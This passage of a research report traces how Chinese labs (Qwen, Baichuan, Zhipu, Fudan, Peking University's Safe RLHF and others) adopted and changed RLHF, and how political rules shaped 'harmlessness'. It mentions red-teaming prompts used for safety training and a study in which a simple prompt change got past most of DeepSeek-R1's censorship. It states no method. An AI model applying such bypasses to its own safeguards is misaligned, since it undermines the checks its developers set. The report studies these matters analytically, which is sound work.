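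For the second stage, the team sorted prompts with about 6,600 tags and chose a sample that balanced variety and difficulty. Qwen models of different sizes wrote the answers, because varied answers are easier for annotators to judge. The annotators scored the answers, and the team formed pairs from the scores. The test results show what the human labels added:

| Origin of the test answers | Accuracy after pre-training | Accuracy after human labels |
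|---|---|---|
| Qwen before RLHF | 62.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen models, including some after RLHF | 61.6% | 69.7% |
| Anthropic's early helpfulness data | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| Anthropic's later helpfulness data | 65.4% | 64.6% |

The labels made the reward model much better at judging Qwen's answers and slightly worse at judging Anthropic's. This fits Baichuan's experience that answers from other models don't help, and it suggests that a Chinese developer could not rely on Anthropic's public comparisons alone. The reward model was also less accurate when the test included answers from Qwen after RLHF. Anthropic had found the same with its newest policies.

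During PPO, the policy generated two answers to each prompt at once, which had worked better than one in Alibaba's internal tests. The team also sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. The answers became slightly less varied, but the reward rose faster and stayed higher.

Like OpenAI, the Qwen team added a pre-training loss to protect the model's general abilities. It found that, with its reward model, the KL penalty was enough to protect performance on tests of common sense and reading comprehension, but not on code and mathematics. OpenAI had less success with the penalty. The Qwen team also warns that a heavy pre-training loss keeps the policy from learning what the reward model favors, while a light one barely protects general abilities. It gives no figures for either finding.

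To evaluate the result, Alibaba had three annotators rank answers to 300 Chinese instructions. The 14-billion-parameter model did clearly better against GPT-3.5 after RLHF than after SFT alone, but GPT-4 did better still. Alibaba published the win rates only as a bar chart. People who downloaded Qwen may not have received the RLHF version, which the report calls Qwen-Chat-RLHF, because the report lists only the base models and Qwen-Chat as released.

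### InternLM and Ziya

*InternLM*, the June 2023 report by Shanghai AI Laboratory, SenseTime and three universities, describes a 104-billion-parameter model. Its account of chat training takes up half a page. The team fine-tuned the model on about 5 million prompts and answers, then trained a reward model to judge whether answers were helpful, harmless and honest. The prompts came from online conversations and from toxic requests that the team had written. Annotators compared answers written by both people and language models.

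The team then ran PPO and reported that RLHF "can help reduce the toxicity of the outputs", but *InternLM* doesn't give the number of comparisons, the PPO settings or any measurement of toxicity. Its safety section compares the model with older ones, such as GPT-3 and LLaMA, on truthfulness and bias, which can't show what RLHF contributed. The paper is therefore evidence that the laboratory used RLHF early and on a very large model, but not that RLHF worked. The laboratory's *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) covers RLHF at much greater length and includes an experiment on a reward model that applies different standards to different kinds of request.

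IDEA built Ziya by training the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on another 110 billion tokens of Chinese and English, then applying SFT and what it calls human-feedback training. According to the model card, *Ziya-LLaMA-13B-v1*, this last stage consisted mainly of PPO. To make up for PPO's weaknesses and speed up training, IDEA added other methods, including feedback from AI models, rewards based on fixed rules, and fine-tuning on answers paired with comments on their quality, which resemble the tags used for MOSS. Because IDEA used these methods together, outsiders can't tell how much PPO contributed.

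IDEA says its software could train all of Ziya's parameters this way on as few as eight 40-gigabyte A100 processors, which have 320 gigabytes of memory in total. Under the memory assumptions used earlier for InstructGPT, PPO with four models of this size would need about 468 gigabytes. IDEA must have saved memory, perhaps by using smaller scoring models and keeping part of the data outside the processors, but it doesn't explain how in the model card.

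IDEA-CCNL released Ziya's reward model, *Ziya-LLaMA-7B-Reward*. IDEA trained it on 40,190 comparisons by its own annotators and 3,600 from public datasets, including HH-RLHF. In one example, a user asks for the name of one kind of air pollution. A correct answer scores 0.76. The same answer with "sulfur dioxide" repeated four times scores −1.36, a version that breaks off in the middle scores −1.82, and an answer about water pollution scores −2.99.

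These faults are obvious, and IDEA acknowledges that the model has trouble with subtler ones. It often fails to distinguish true factual claims from false ones, and it is unreliable when two answers are similar in quality, as Baichuan's figures would suggest. Its scores also can't be compared across tasks. Zhipu dealt with that problem by subtracting the score of a reference answer.

The later model card for IDEA-CCNL's *Ziya-LLaMA-13B-v1.1* credits a better reinforcement learning strategy with improving accuracy, mathematics and safety. But IDEA also changed the mixture of fine-tuning data, so the improvement can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

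### Peking University's Safe RLHF

The most original method came from Peking University. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, because a single label forces annotators to weigh one quality against the other. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is more harmless, so an annotator who has to choose one must decide which quality matters more. Baichuan used one reward model for both qualities, although several of the developers of Safe RLHF were among the seven Peking University researchers on the Baichuan 2 report.

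In Safe RLHF, annotators first mark each answer as safe or unsafe. They then rank the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. This made them agree with one another more often, on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety marks train a cost model, which gives harmful answers high scores. Its loss for a pair is

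$$-\log\sigma(c_w - c_l) - \log\sigma(s_w c_w) - \log\sigma(s_l c_l),$$

where $c_w$ is the cost of the more harmful answer and $c_l$ that of the other. The sign $s$ is +1 for an answer that annotators marked as unsafe and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual pairwise loss, which leaves the zero point arbitrary. The other two terms make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe. A safe answer with a cost of 2 adds 2.13 to the loss, while one with a cost of −2 adds only 0.13.

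With a meaningful zero, the team could treat safety as a condition to meet rather than a quality to maximize:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[C(x,y)\right] + d \le 0.$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $C$ is the cost, and the averages run over the policy's answers. The policy should be as helpful as possible while its average cost stays below $-d$, so a larger $d$ is stricter. To solve this with PPO, the team turned the condition into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

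$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \left[-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d\right)\right].$$

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating $\lambda$, which rises while the average cost is too high and falls once the policy meets the condition. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the harmful answer has the better combined score, 2 against 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the refusal scores higher, 2 against 1. When $\lambda$ falls, helpfulness counts for more, which should discourage needless refusals.

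A large $\lambda$ would also make PPO's updates larger. In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which describes a later dataset, the Peking group divides the combined objective by $1+\lambda$, so at $\lambda = 3$ helpfulness has a weight of one quarter and safety three quarters.

The team applied the method three times to its own reproduction of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had been through SFT in English, producing Beaver-v1 to Beaver-v3. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model and added the prompts that worked to the training set. Annotators found 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the test prompts harmful, but only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Based on their comparisons, Beaver-v3's Elo rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons between the two.

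These are large improvements, although Alpaca was easy to improve because it had no safety training. Some of the test prompts also came from the same attacks as the training prompts. Three rounds of new data probably account for part of the gain, so the comparison doesn't measure the cost model's effect alone.

The team also trained ordinary PPO on single overall preferences. The policy became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. In another experiment, the team replaced the adjustable $\lambda$ with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one quality for the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 also did worse than Safe RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge. This gives some support to the adjustable weight, but a fixed weight the team didn't test might work as well. If $\lambda$ eventually settles at some value,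 the policy ends up maximizing the same combination as with a fixed weight of that size, and the team tested nothing between 0.5 and 1 or between 1 and 2.

The method also guarantees safety only on average. If 90 answers have a cost of −1 and 10 have a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies the condition at $d = 0$ although a tenth of the answers are harmful. Dai and colleagues wanted to limit the cost of every answer but considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several later attempts to fix this problem, including HC-RLHF, which replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability.

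### Avoiding PPO

Some Chinese developers looked for a way to use preferences without PPO. In April 2023, three months before the Fudan study, researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy and Tsinghua published a simpler method, *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). It collects several answers to each prompt before training. The answers can come from the model itself, from ChatGPT or from people. A reward model or human annotators then rank them.

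Training makes the model's own probabilities follow that ranking. For each answer, $p$ is the average log-probability per token, and the loss is

$$\sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\ p_i - p_j),$$

where $r$ is the answer's reward. If the better answer has an average of −1.2 and the worse one −0.9, the pair adds 0.3 to the loss. Once the better answer is the more probable one, the pair adds nothing. A second term trains the model to imitate the best answer, as in SFT. RRHF needs no critic and no reference model, so it keeps one or two models in memory instead of four. The researchers report that it took only 30 more lines of code than SFT.

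On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, annotators preferred RRHF's answer in 27% of comparisons and PPO's in 25%, and called the other 48% ties. This is a good result for such a simple method, but the PPO run used settings that a software library provided for a different model, so a better-tuned run might have won.

RRHF is limited mainly by the quality of the answers it starts with. The trained model's average reward came close to that of the best answer in each set, which suggests that it mostly learned to write such answers at the first attempt. Further improvement requires new answers, which PPO samples continuously during training. When the researchers had the RRHF model write a new set and trained again, annotators preferred the second version in 10% of comparisons and called the rest ties.

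The developers of TigerBot, another Chinese chatbot, used rejection sampling, according to *ChatRadio-Valuer* (2023), a paper on radiology reports. At Alibaba, simpler alternatives did not replace PPO that year. Most of the researchers behind RRHF, one of those alternatives, also co-wrote the Qwen report, which describes training with all four PPO models.

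## What did "harmless" cover in the Chinese versions?

In the Chinese papers, "harmless" mostly covered the same things as at Anthropic, such as insults, discrimination, crime and danger to the user. The definitions could also include political content. The Fudan group mentioned "political sensitivity", Zhipu asked annotators to watch for content that could provoke controversy, and Baichuan tested its models on "sensitive topics". From 15 August 2023, Chinese rules required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". But none of these developers published political rules for its annotators, or measured how much of a chatbot's political caution came from RLHF.

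### Fudan's and Zhipu's definitions

Zheng and colleagues took their definition of harmlessness from Anthropic's 2021 paper on assistants. Under that definition, a harmless model avoids offensive or discriminatory language and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, though Anthropic acknowledged that cultures differ about what is harmful. Zheng and colleagues add that harm depends on use. For example, toxic text does damage in a public chatbot but can help researchers train a toxicity detector. They mention using more precise criteria in practice but don't publish those criteria or the instructions for the annotators who labeled their 8,000 Chinese pairs on harmlessness.

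Their sample prompts are about everyday ethics and danger, and none is about politics. In one, the user asks whether a man was right to eat a takeaway meal that nobody had collected. The SFT model's answer is that this shows his honesty and sense of justice, while the PPO model's is that it was wrong and that the food may belong to someone else. Other prompts are about suicide, illegal drugs and scams.

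Zheng and colleagues' English model improved greatly on harmful prompts after PPO. They list "political sensitivity" among the issues it handled better, along with privacy and prejudice against minorities, but give no separate score for political prompts. The reward model for this English version was trained on Anthropic's comparisons, so any political caution it rewarded probably came from American crowdworkers.

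Zhipu's criterion was broader. Hou and colleagues asked annotators to consider whether an answer was harmful or toxic, and whether it could provoke controversy. The paper gives no examples of controversial answers, but a frank opinion about religion, a celebrity or a government policy might qualify. Annotators also gave a single verdict covering both helpfulness and safety, so if they preferred a vague answer to a frank one, the label doesn't show whether they found the frank answer inaccurate, badly written or too controversial. Separate safety labels, like those in Peking University's Safe RLHF, would have made this easier to check.

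### Baichuan 2's safety procedure

Baichuan described its safety work in more detail. Yang and colleagues began with the pre-training data, using rules and models to remove violence, pornography, racial discrimination, hate speech and other harmful content. They don't say whether the other harmful content included political material.

The team also collected several million Chinese and English webpages from hundreds of reputable websites representing "various positive value domains", including policy, law, vulnerable groups, general values and traditional virtues. It then sampled these pages more often during training. Yang and colleagues don't name the websites or say how much more often they sampled the pages.

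For the chat models, ten experts with internet security experience wrote the first safety prompts. The wider procedure covered six types of attack and more than 100 categories of safety values. The team retrieved relevant passages from the pre-training data to create the answers, so the favored websites may have shaped these answers too. This produced about 1,000 examples for a first round of safety training.

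The experts then guided an outsourced team of 50 people, who produced 200,000 prompts by attacking the resulting model. Baichuan used the prompts to generate answers at different levels of safety. It first applied DPO, with a limited amount of labeled data, to fix specific weaknesses. It then ran PPO with a reward model that combined helpfulness and harmlessness, though Yang and colleagues don't explain how it weighted the two.

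### What Baichuan's tests measured

Baichuan reported that safety training made its model more harmless but no less helpful, a finding that is hard to assess. The team published the result only as a chart without numbers, and didn't describe the prompts or say who judged the answers.

A second test, Toxigen, measured toxic language about 13 minority groups. Baichuan ran it on the base models, so the results reflect pre-training, not RLHF. Lower scores are better. Baichuan's 13-billion-parameter model scored 11.48, and Meta's Llama 2 of the same size scored 13.24. At 7 billion parameters, the scores were 11.72 and 12.28. The differences are small, and the two companies' training data differed in many other ways, so the test is weak evidence that Baichuan's filtering worked.

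For the chat models, Baichuan built its own test. Annotators wrote 1,400 prompts, and the team expanded them to 70,000, with 10,000 in each of seven categories. Averaging the published scores for the other six categories shows how unusual "sensitive topics" was:

| Chat model | Sensitive topics | Average of the other six categories |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan 2, 13B | 87.1% | 99.1% |
| Baichuan 2, 7B | 78.2% | 98.1% |
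| ChatGLM2-6B | 61.8% | 98.1% |
| Vicuna, 13B | 61.0% | 98.9% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 53.4% | 98.7% |
| Chinese Alpaca 2, 13B | 53.2% | 95.0% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 51.9% | 97.3% |

Baichuan's safety advantage over Vicuna, an open model fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations, came almost entirely from sensitive topics. On those topics, the larger Baichuan model led Vicuna by 26 points and the smaller one led by 17. Outside them, the larger model was only 0.2 points ahead and the smaller one was behind.

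Yang and colleagues define sensitive topics as racial hatred, international political issues, legal loopholes, relations between humans and AI, and similar matters. One sample prompt is "Do you support hegemonism?", which uses a word that Chinese officials often apply to American power. Another is about whether humans or AI are smarter. Chinese domestic politics is not on the list, although the list is open-ended.

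The paper doesn't explain what counts as a safe answer to such questions. A model might pass by refusing, giving several views or repeating the government's position. Baichuan also wrote the test, so its models may have had an advantage over those built to other standards.

### The Interim Measures

In July 2023 the Chinese government issued its first rules specifically for generative AI services. According to the promulgation order in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the internet regulator approved the text on 23 May, and six other government bodies agreed to it. The rules took effect on 15 August. In China Law Translate's English version, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) give providers these duties, among others:

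- Article 4 requires them to uphold core socialist values. It bans content that incites subversion of the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information. Providers must also take measures against discrimination.
- Article 7 requires lawful sources of training data and measures to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse.
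- Article 8 requires clear, specific rules for people who label data, training for those people and spot checks of their work.
- Article 14 requires providers who discover illegal content to stop it, correct the problem through measures such as "model optimization training", and report it to the authorities.
- Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people.
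- Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data and labeling rules to inspectors on request.

Much of Article 4 overlaps with Anthropic's idea of harm, but its protection of the political system and the nation's image does not. Articles 8 and 19 apply to the annotation used for RLHF, and regulators can ask for labeling rules that the published papers leave out. None of the articles requires RLHF, and a company could meet the duty to retrain under Article 14 with SFT, DPO or PPO.

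The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt universities and companies that develop models without offering them to that public. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) explain in *平衡与发展*, a law-firm commentary, that the government added this exemption in response to comments on the draft it published on 11 April. Researchers studying PPO in a laboratory could therefore define harm however they liked, while a public service such as ChatGLM had to comply with the rules.

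The MOSS chatbot and ChatGLM-6B came out before the draft rules. The reports on InternLM and Fudan's PPO experiments appeared in June and July, before the rules took effect on 15 August. Baichuan 2 and Qwen followed in September, and Zhipu published its account of RLHF in April 2024. Baichuan probably did much of its safety work before 15 August, but it could already read the draft. Earlier developers also faced political limits, since Article 4 refers to content that other laws and regulations already prohibited.

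### Could RLHF teach political refusals?

RLHF can teach a model to avoid political questions the same way it teaches one to refuse to help with a scam. Annotators would only have to choose the refusal in enough pairs of responses. Anthropic warned in 2022 that the method could be used for censorship.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows that a modest but consistent preference for refusals among annotators could make a model refuse far more often. Suppose the SFT model refuses a certain kind of question 5% of the time, and the reward model scores refusals 0.5 higher than answers. With a KL weight of 0.1, the odds of a refusal rise by a factor of $e^{5}$, or about 148, and the best policy refuses about 89% of the time.

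To show that this happened, a developer would have to ask its SFT model and its post-PPO policy the same political questions, with no filter on the output. Fudan and Zhipu compared such models on other prompts but reported no separate political results. Baichuan's before-and-after test combined several kinds of safety training. Outsiders usually see only the finished chatbot, whose refusals can have several causes.

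Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three ways to control political content: filtering the pre-training data, training on preferences or written guidelines, and adding controls when the chatbot is in use. As evidence for the second, they cite a report that China's regulator requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. This is good evidence of political requirements but weaker evidence that companies used RLHF to meet them, because SFT or a keyword filter could be enough.

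Pre-training data alone can change a model's political answers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued pre-training Llama 2 on news scripted by the Chinese government, then gave it standard English-language chat training. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect in the same direction. The extra weight Baichuan gave to pages about policy and values might have had a similar effect, without any political preference pairs.

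Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tested whether training data could explain refusals too. They asked several chatbots 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, a 2023 Baichuan model refused 60% of the time and a ChatGLM model 10%, while no foreign model refused more than 3%. If Chinese training text were the main cause, the Chinese models should have refused much less in English. They refused somewhat less, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. That gap narrowed on less sensitive questions.

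This suggests that companies restricted political answers deliberately, though Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't prove regulation was the cause. The ChatGLM version they tested dates from before the Interim Measures took effect, which fits a regulatory explanation, but it is only one model, and its academic origins might explain its openness instead. The comparison between languages also can't show whether the restrictions came from RLHF, SFT or filters.

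Other studies have looked for effects of training after pre-training. *R1dacted* (2025) collected more than 10,000 prompts that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 censored. Models trained to imitate R1's answers, a process called distillation, picked up some of this censorship, so a model can learn refusals without any preference training of its own. A simple change to the prompt got around most of the censorship, which suggests that R1 had often learned the information it withheld. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compared the internal activity of Qwen2.5's base and chat versions. The differences on China-sensitive prompts are consistent with an effect of later training, but the researchers don't claim that Alibaba intended it. Later training includes SFT as well as reinforcement learning, so neither study isolates RLHF.

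Some blocks operate outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's online service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of answering political prompts. Chinese regulators have also pushed companies to improve their data and filters. Pan and Xu quote a report on a 2025 enforcement campaign in which the regulator wrote that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for collecting webpages, while other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. The quoted passage does not mention preference training.

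## What did the Chinese groups take from OpenAI and Anthropic, and what did they add?

The Chinese groups took their basic method from OpenAI, and a large set of preference pairs and much of their vocabulary from Anthropic. They collected their own Chinese comparisons, chose most of their own PPO settings and solved engineering problems that neither company had written about. Several groups then released code, models or data for others to use. According to Fudan and Zhipu, getting RLHF to work on their own models was much harder than learning what the method was.

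### What they borrowed

The groups documented these main borrowings themselves. Some came from outside the two companies.

| Component | Source | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss for the reward model | OpenAI | Fudan's PPO group, MOSS, Baichuan, Zhipu |
| PPO with a KL penalty | OpenAI | Fudan's PPO group, Baichuan, Alibaba, Zhipu; MOSS for comparison only |
| Pre-training loss during PPO | OpenAI | Fudan's PPO group, Alibaba |
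| Imitation term in the reward model's loss | Anthropic | Fudan's PPO group |
| Preference model pre-training | Anthropic | Alibaba |
| HH-RLHF preference pairs | Anthropic | Fudan's PPO group, IDEA, the RRHF team |
| Red-teaming prompts | Anthropic | MOSS |
| The aims "helpful, honest and harmless" | Anthropic | MOSS, Shanghai AI Laboratory; Fudan's PPO group and Zhipu in part |
| Claude's principles, as a guide for labeling | Anthropic | Baichuan |
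| Conversations written by language models | OpenAI's models | MOSS |
| GPT-4 as labeler or judge | OpenAI | MOSS, Fudan's PPO group, Zhipu, Peking University |
| LLaMA weights | Meta | Fudan's PPO group, IDEA, Peking University |
| CodeGen weights | Salesforce | MOSS |
| DPO | Stanford University | Baichuan, Zhipu |
| ZeRO, a memory-saving technique in DeepSpeed | Microsoft | Fudan's PPO group, MOSS, Baichuan |

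OpenAI's influence on the methods began before InstructGPT. Yang and colleagues cite InstructGPT for Baichuan's reward model loss, but Zheng and colleagues credit both the loss and the token-by-token KL penalty to OpenAI's 2020 paper on summarization. Hou and colleagues, describing DPO, trace the statistical idea behind the loss to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry.

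The Fudan group also borrowed something smaller from Anthropic, the imitation term. It gives the reward model a second output layer that predicts the words of the preferred answer, so the model is trained to write good answers and to score answers at the same time. The group gave the term a weight of 1 in every experiment and reported no run without it, so its contribution is unknown.

The data would have been harder to replace. The Fudan group took about four times as many English comparisons from Anthropic's data as it paid annotators to label in Chinese.

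Anthropic's red-teaming prompts gave the MOSS team the aggressive requests it had failed to get from OpenAI's models, which tended not to write them. Sun and colleagues later tested MOSS on RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how toxic a model's continuations of a text are. MOSS had the lowest toxicity of the models they compared, including the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT. They credit the harmlessness examples, which made up only 7% of the fine-tuning data. But OpenAI's models wrote the replies in those examples, and the team doesn't report how many of the final prompts were derived from Anthropic's. The low toxicity may therefore be due as much to OpenAI's safety training as to Anthropic's prompts.

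The groups didn't all mean the same thing by "helpful, honest and harmless." The MOSS team mainly treated honesty as the chatbot's ability to describe itself correctly. Zheng and colleagues evaluated only helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhipu treated factual accuracy as one part of helpfulness. Baichuan didn't list the Claude-like principles that its labelers followed.

MOSS relied more on OpenAI's products than on its papers. OpenAI's models wrote the conversations, judged the preference pairs, and sorted users' prompts into categories such as code and role-playing, which the team used to choose new seeds. The other groups used GPT-4 mostly as a cheap second judge. To support trusting it, Zheng and colleagues cite two 2023 university studies, *AlpacaFarm* and *Judging LLM-as-a-judge*, which found that automatic comparisons can come reasonably close to human ones.

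The groups also needed a base model. When the MOSS project began, Meta had not yet released LLaMA, and Sun and colleagues write that no Chinese language model met their requirements. They chose CodeGen partly because its training data resembled the mixture they wanted. The Fudan PPO group started a few months later and could use LLaMA and a Chinese version of it.

ZeRO made training possible on ordinary eight-processor machines. Normally, each processor keeps its own copy of all the optimizer's data. The Fudan group used ZeRO stage 2, which splits that data and the gradients among the processors. Under the memory assumptions used earlier for InstructGPT, training a 7-billion-parameter model this way takes about 26 gigabytes per processor instead of 112. Without such a technique, an 80-gigabyte processor would not have had enough memory to train even one of the two models that PPO trains.

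### Why the PPO settings differ

The groups agreed on the algorithm but not on its settings. The learning rate determines the size of each update to a model's parameters, and the table gives it in millionths.

| Model | Policy learning rate | Critic learning rate | KL weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 7B | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.05 |
| MOSS, 16B (comparison run) | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| ChatGLM, 6B and 32B | 1 | 1 | Not reported |
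| Qwen | 1 | 5 | 0.04 |
| Baichuan 2, 7B and 13B | 5 | 5 | 0.2, falling to 0.005 |

Only the MOSS run used both OpenAI's published KL weight and its clipping limit. Baichuan set its clipping limit to 0.1, half of OpenAI's, and its policy's learning rate was ten times Fudan's. The highest KL weight in the table is 40 times the lowest.

Baichuan changed the training objective during the run by lowering the KL weight from 0.2 to 0.005. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, and one scores 0.1 higher. At a weight of 0.2, the ideal policy is about 1.6 times as likely to give the higher-scoring answer as the other. At 0.005, it is about 485 million times as likely. The penalty therefore constrains the policy strongly at the start and hardly at all by the end, although the policy may not have time to move very far before training stops. Fudan's group instead reported its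 main result with a constant weight.

The groups chose different settings, so the published papers probably weren't enough to choose good ones. The differences suggest that the groups did their own trial and error, and Zheng and colleagues describe theirs at length. The evidence is weaker for the companies, because Yang and colleagues and Hou and colleagues don't explain how they chose their values, some of which may have been software defaults.

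The table can't show whose settings were best, because training length alone could reverse the apparent order. With Adam, the usual optimizer, one update typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate. If each step or iteration made a single update, Fudan's 10,000-step run could have moved a parameter by up to 0.005, Baichuan's 350 iterations by up to 0.00175, and Zhipu's longest reported run, of 800 iterations, by up to 0.0008. Baichuan's policy could then have moved less than Fudan's, despite its much higher learning rate. Neither Baichuan nor Zhipu reports how many updates an iteration contained, so the real distances may be quite different.

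Differences in reward scale also make the KL penalties hard to compare. MOSS's preference model gave scores from about −10 to 10, and Sun and colleagues mention no normalization before PPO. The Fudan group rescaled its rewards to a standard deviation of about 1. If the MOSS run used raw scores, its KL penalty was probably much weaker than comparing 0.02 with 0.05 suggests. Zhipu didn't normalize its rewards.

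A fair test would change only the settings and keep the starting model, reward model and prompts the same. The Fudan group ran such tests on its 7-billion-parameter model, but they don't show whether Baichuan's settings were right for Baichuan's models.

### What the groups published in return

The Fudan group contributed the most to other researchers working on PPO. It released the PPO-max code and its Chinese and English reward models, which it said would generalize well to other models and save developers the cost of labeling new comparisons. The usefulness of the reward models is less certain than that of the code, because in the main experiments each one scored a policy built on its own base model, and Baichuan found that answers from other developers' models didn't improve its own reward model.

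Wang and colleagues then released Anthropic's HH-RLHF data with a preference strength for every pair. They also released their training code and a validation set that GPT-4 had relabeled. Anyone already using HH-RLHF could try Fudan's corrections without first training ten reward models.

Baichuan released both chat models. It also promised checkpoints of its 7-billion-parameter base model, saved between 220 billion and 2.64 trillion tokens of pre-training. These are useful for studying how a language model acquires knowledge, but they don't help anyone reproduce Baichuan's RLHF.

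Zhipu mainly contributed practical advice for a chatbot already in use, such as subtracting a reference answer's score from the reward. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that another 2023 paper had a similar idea of replacing absolute rewards with relative ones. Zhipu's version is still useful because it fits into ordinary PPO with little overhead.

The groups also borrowed from one another. Yang and colleagues modeled Baichuan's safety test on BeaverTails, a safety dataset from the Peking University group behind Safe RLHF. The two teams shared several members, so Baichuan may have learned of the idea from them as much as from a paper.

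### Who used the Chinese findings?

Some of Fudan's recommendations soon became common practice in China, although it is hard to tell how much Fudan influenced this. Two months after the group recommended training the critic alone before PPO, Baichuan and Alibaba both reported doing so, Alibaba for 50 steps. Neither company named a source for the idea. They may have read the Fudan study, or run into the same problem and solved it the same way.

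The same uncertainty applies to later software. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source framework whose developers include engineers at ByteDance, Tencent, NetEase and Alibaba. Its techniques for stabilizing PPO closely resemble those in PPO-max. They include a KL penalty, a pre-training loss, normalized rewards, a critic copied from the reward model and an initial period in which only the critic learns. The policy's learning rate in its test run was also the same as Fudan's.

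But OpenRLHF keeps learning-rate warmup, which the Fudan group wanted to replace with critic pre-training, and it normalizes advantages across all processors, while Fudan preferred to adjust only the rewards. Most of the shared techniques had earlier sources, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that the developers copied PPO-max. The later version of *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists a Wei Shen as a co-author, and the same name appears on the Fudan study of PPO. It may be the same person, but the name is common.

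Anthropic's data also remained in use. Hu and colleagues trained their test reward model on about 200,000 pairs from three public sources, including Anthropic's. GPT-4 rated the PPO model's answers above the SFT model's in 63.5% of comparisons, and the DPO model's above the SFT model's in 60.1%. The test used only 160 prompts, so the difference between PPO and DPO could easily be due to chance, as it could in Zhipu's tests.

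The clearest use outside China is by Yeh and Li at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who tested Fudan's preference strength in their 2025 comparison of data-cleaning methods and found that another method worked better.

Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and papers, featured the PPO study by Zheng and colleagues in its daily selection on 12 July 2023. The group also presented a version of it, *Delve into PPO* by Zheng, Dou and colleagues, at a workshop of NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Both show that the work attracted interest, but not that other laboratories changed how they trained their models.

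In 2023 the Fudan researchers noticed that a reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to how well PPO would go. Two years later, many of them returned to this problem with a new benchmark. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that existing tests of reward models may not reflect how useful the models are for alignment, partly because the tests cover too narrow a range of data.

### Does a citation show dependence?

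A group can cite work it didn't need. Hou and colleagues cite "Zheng et al. 2023b", almost certainly the Fudan study, as an example of PPO research on small models, in order to contrast it with what Zhipu was doing. It would be a mistake to count that citation as evidence that the study influenced how people train models.

A group can also be influenced by earlier work without citing it, as the example of critic pre-training suggests. Copied details are usually better evidence of influence than citations. The MOSS team's PPO settings, for example, match OpenAI's so closely that the team very likely borrowed them directly. Shared data and model weights are stronger evidence still, because a team could have come up with the pairwise loss independently, but not Anthropic's 160,000 preference pairs.

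If OpenAI had never published the InstructGPT paper, Chinese researchers could still have read OpenAI's 2020 paper on summarization, which used the same basic method. They would also have had Anthropic's account of RLHF for chatbots and, from July 2023, Meta's description of its own RLHF for Llama 2. Losing any one of these papers might have delayed the Chinese work without preventing it, but losing all of them would have been a much greater loss.

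### The case that publication mattered most

The Chinese groups had to change little of the basic design, which is the best argument for the importance of publication. Baichuan, Zhipu, Alibaba and Fudan all used the same three stages and the same four models in PPO. They could start with a method that OpenAI had already shown to work on a very large model, instead of first finding out whether human preferences were worth collecting. Even their warnings about problems such as unstable training and the loss of general abilities often came from American papers.

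The MOSS team's comparison run also supports this view. PPO improved a 16-billion-parameter model with settings close to OpenAI's, so the published method seems to have been good enough for at least that model.

Because Anthropic published its comparison data for free, the Fudan group also avoided a large annotation bill. The data made the group's research on noisy labels much easier too, since it required a large dataset that other people had already studied.

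### The case that engineering was the main obstacle

The InstructGPT and Anthropic papers had been available for more than seven months when ChatGPT appeared, but the projects described here began or turned to RLHF only afterwards. This was partly because ChatGPT showed how popular such a model could be. Even then, more than seven months passed before Fudan published its detailed study of how to keep PPO stable.

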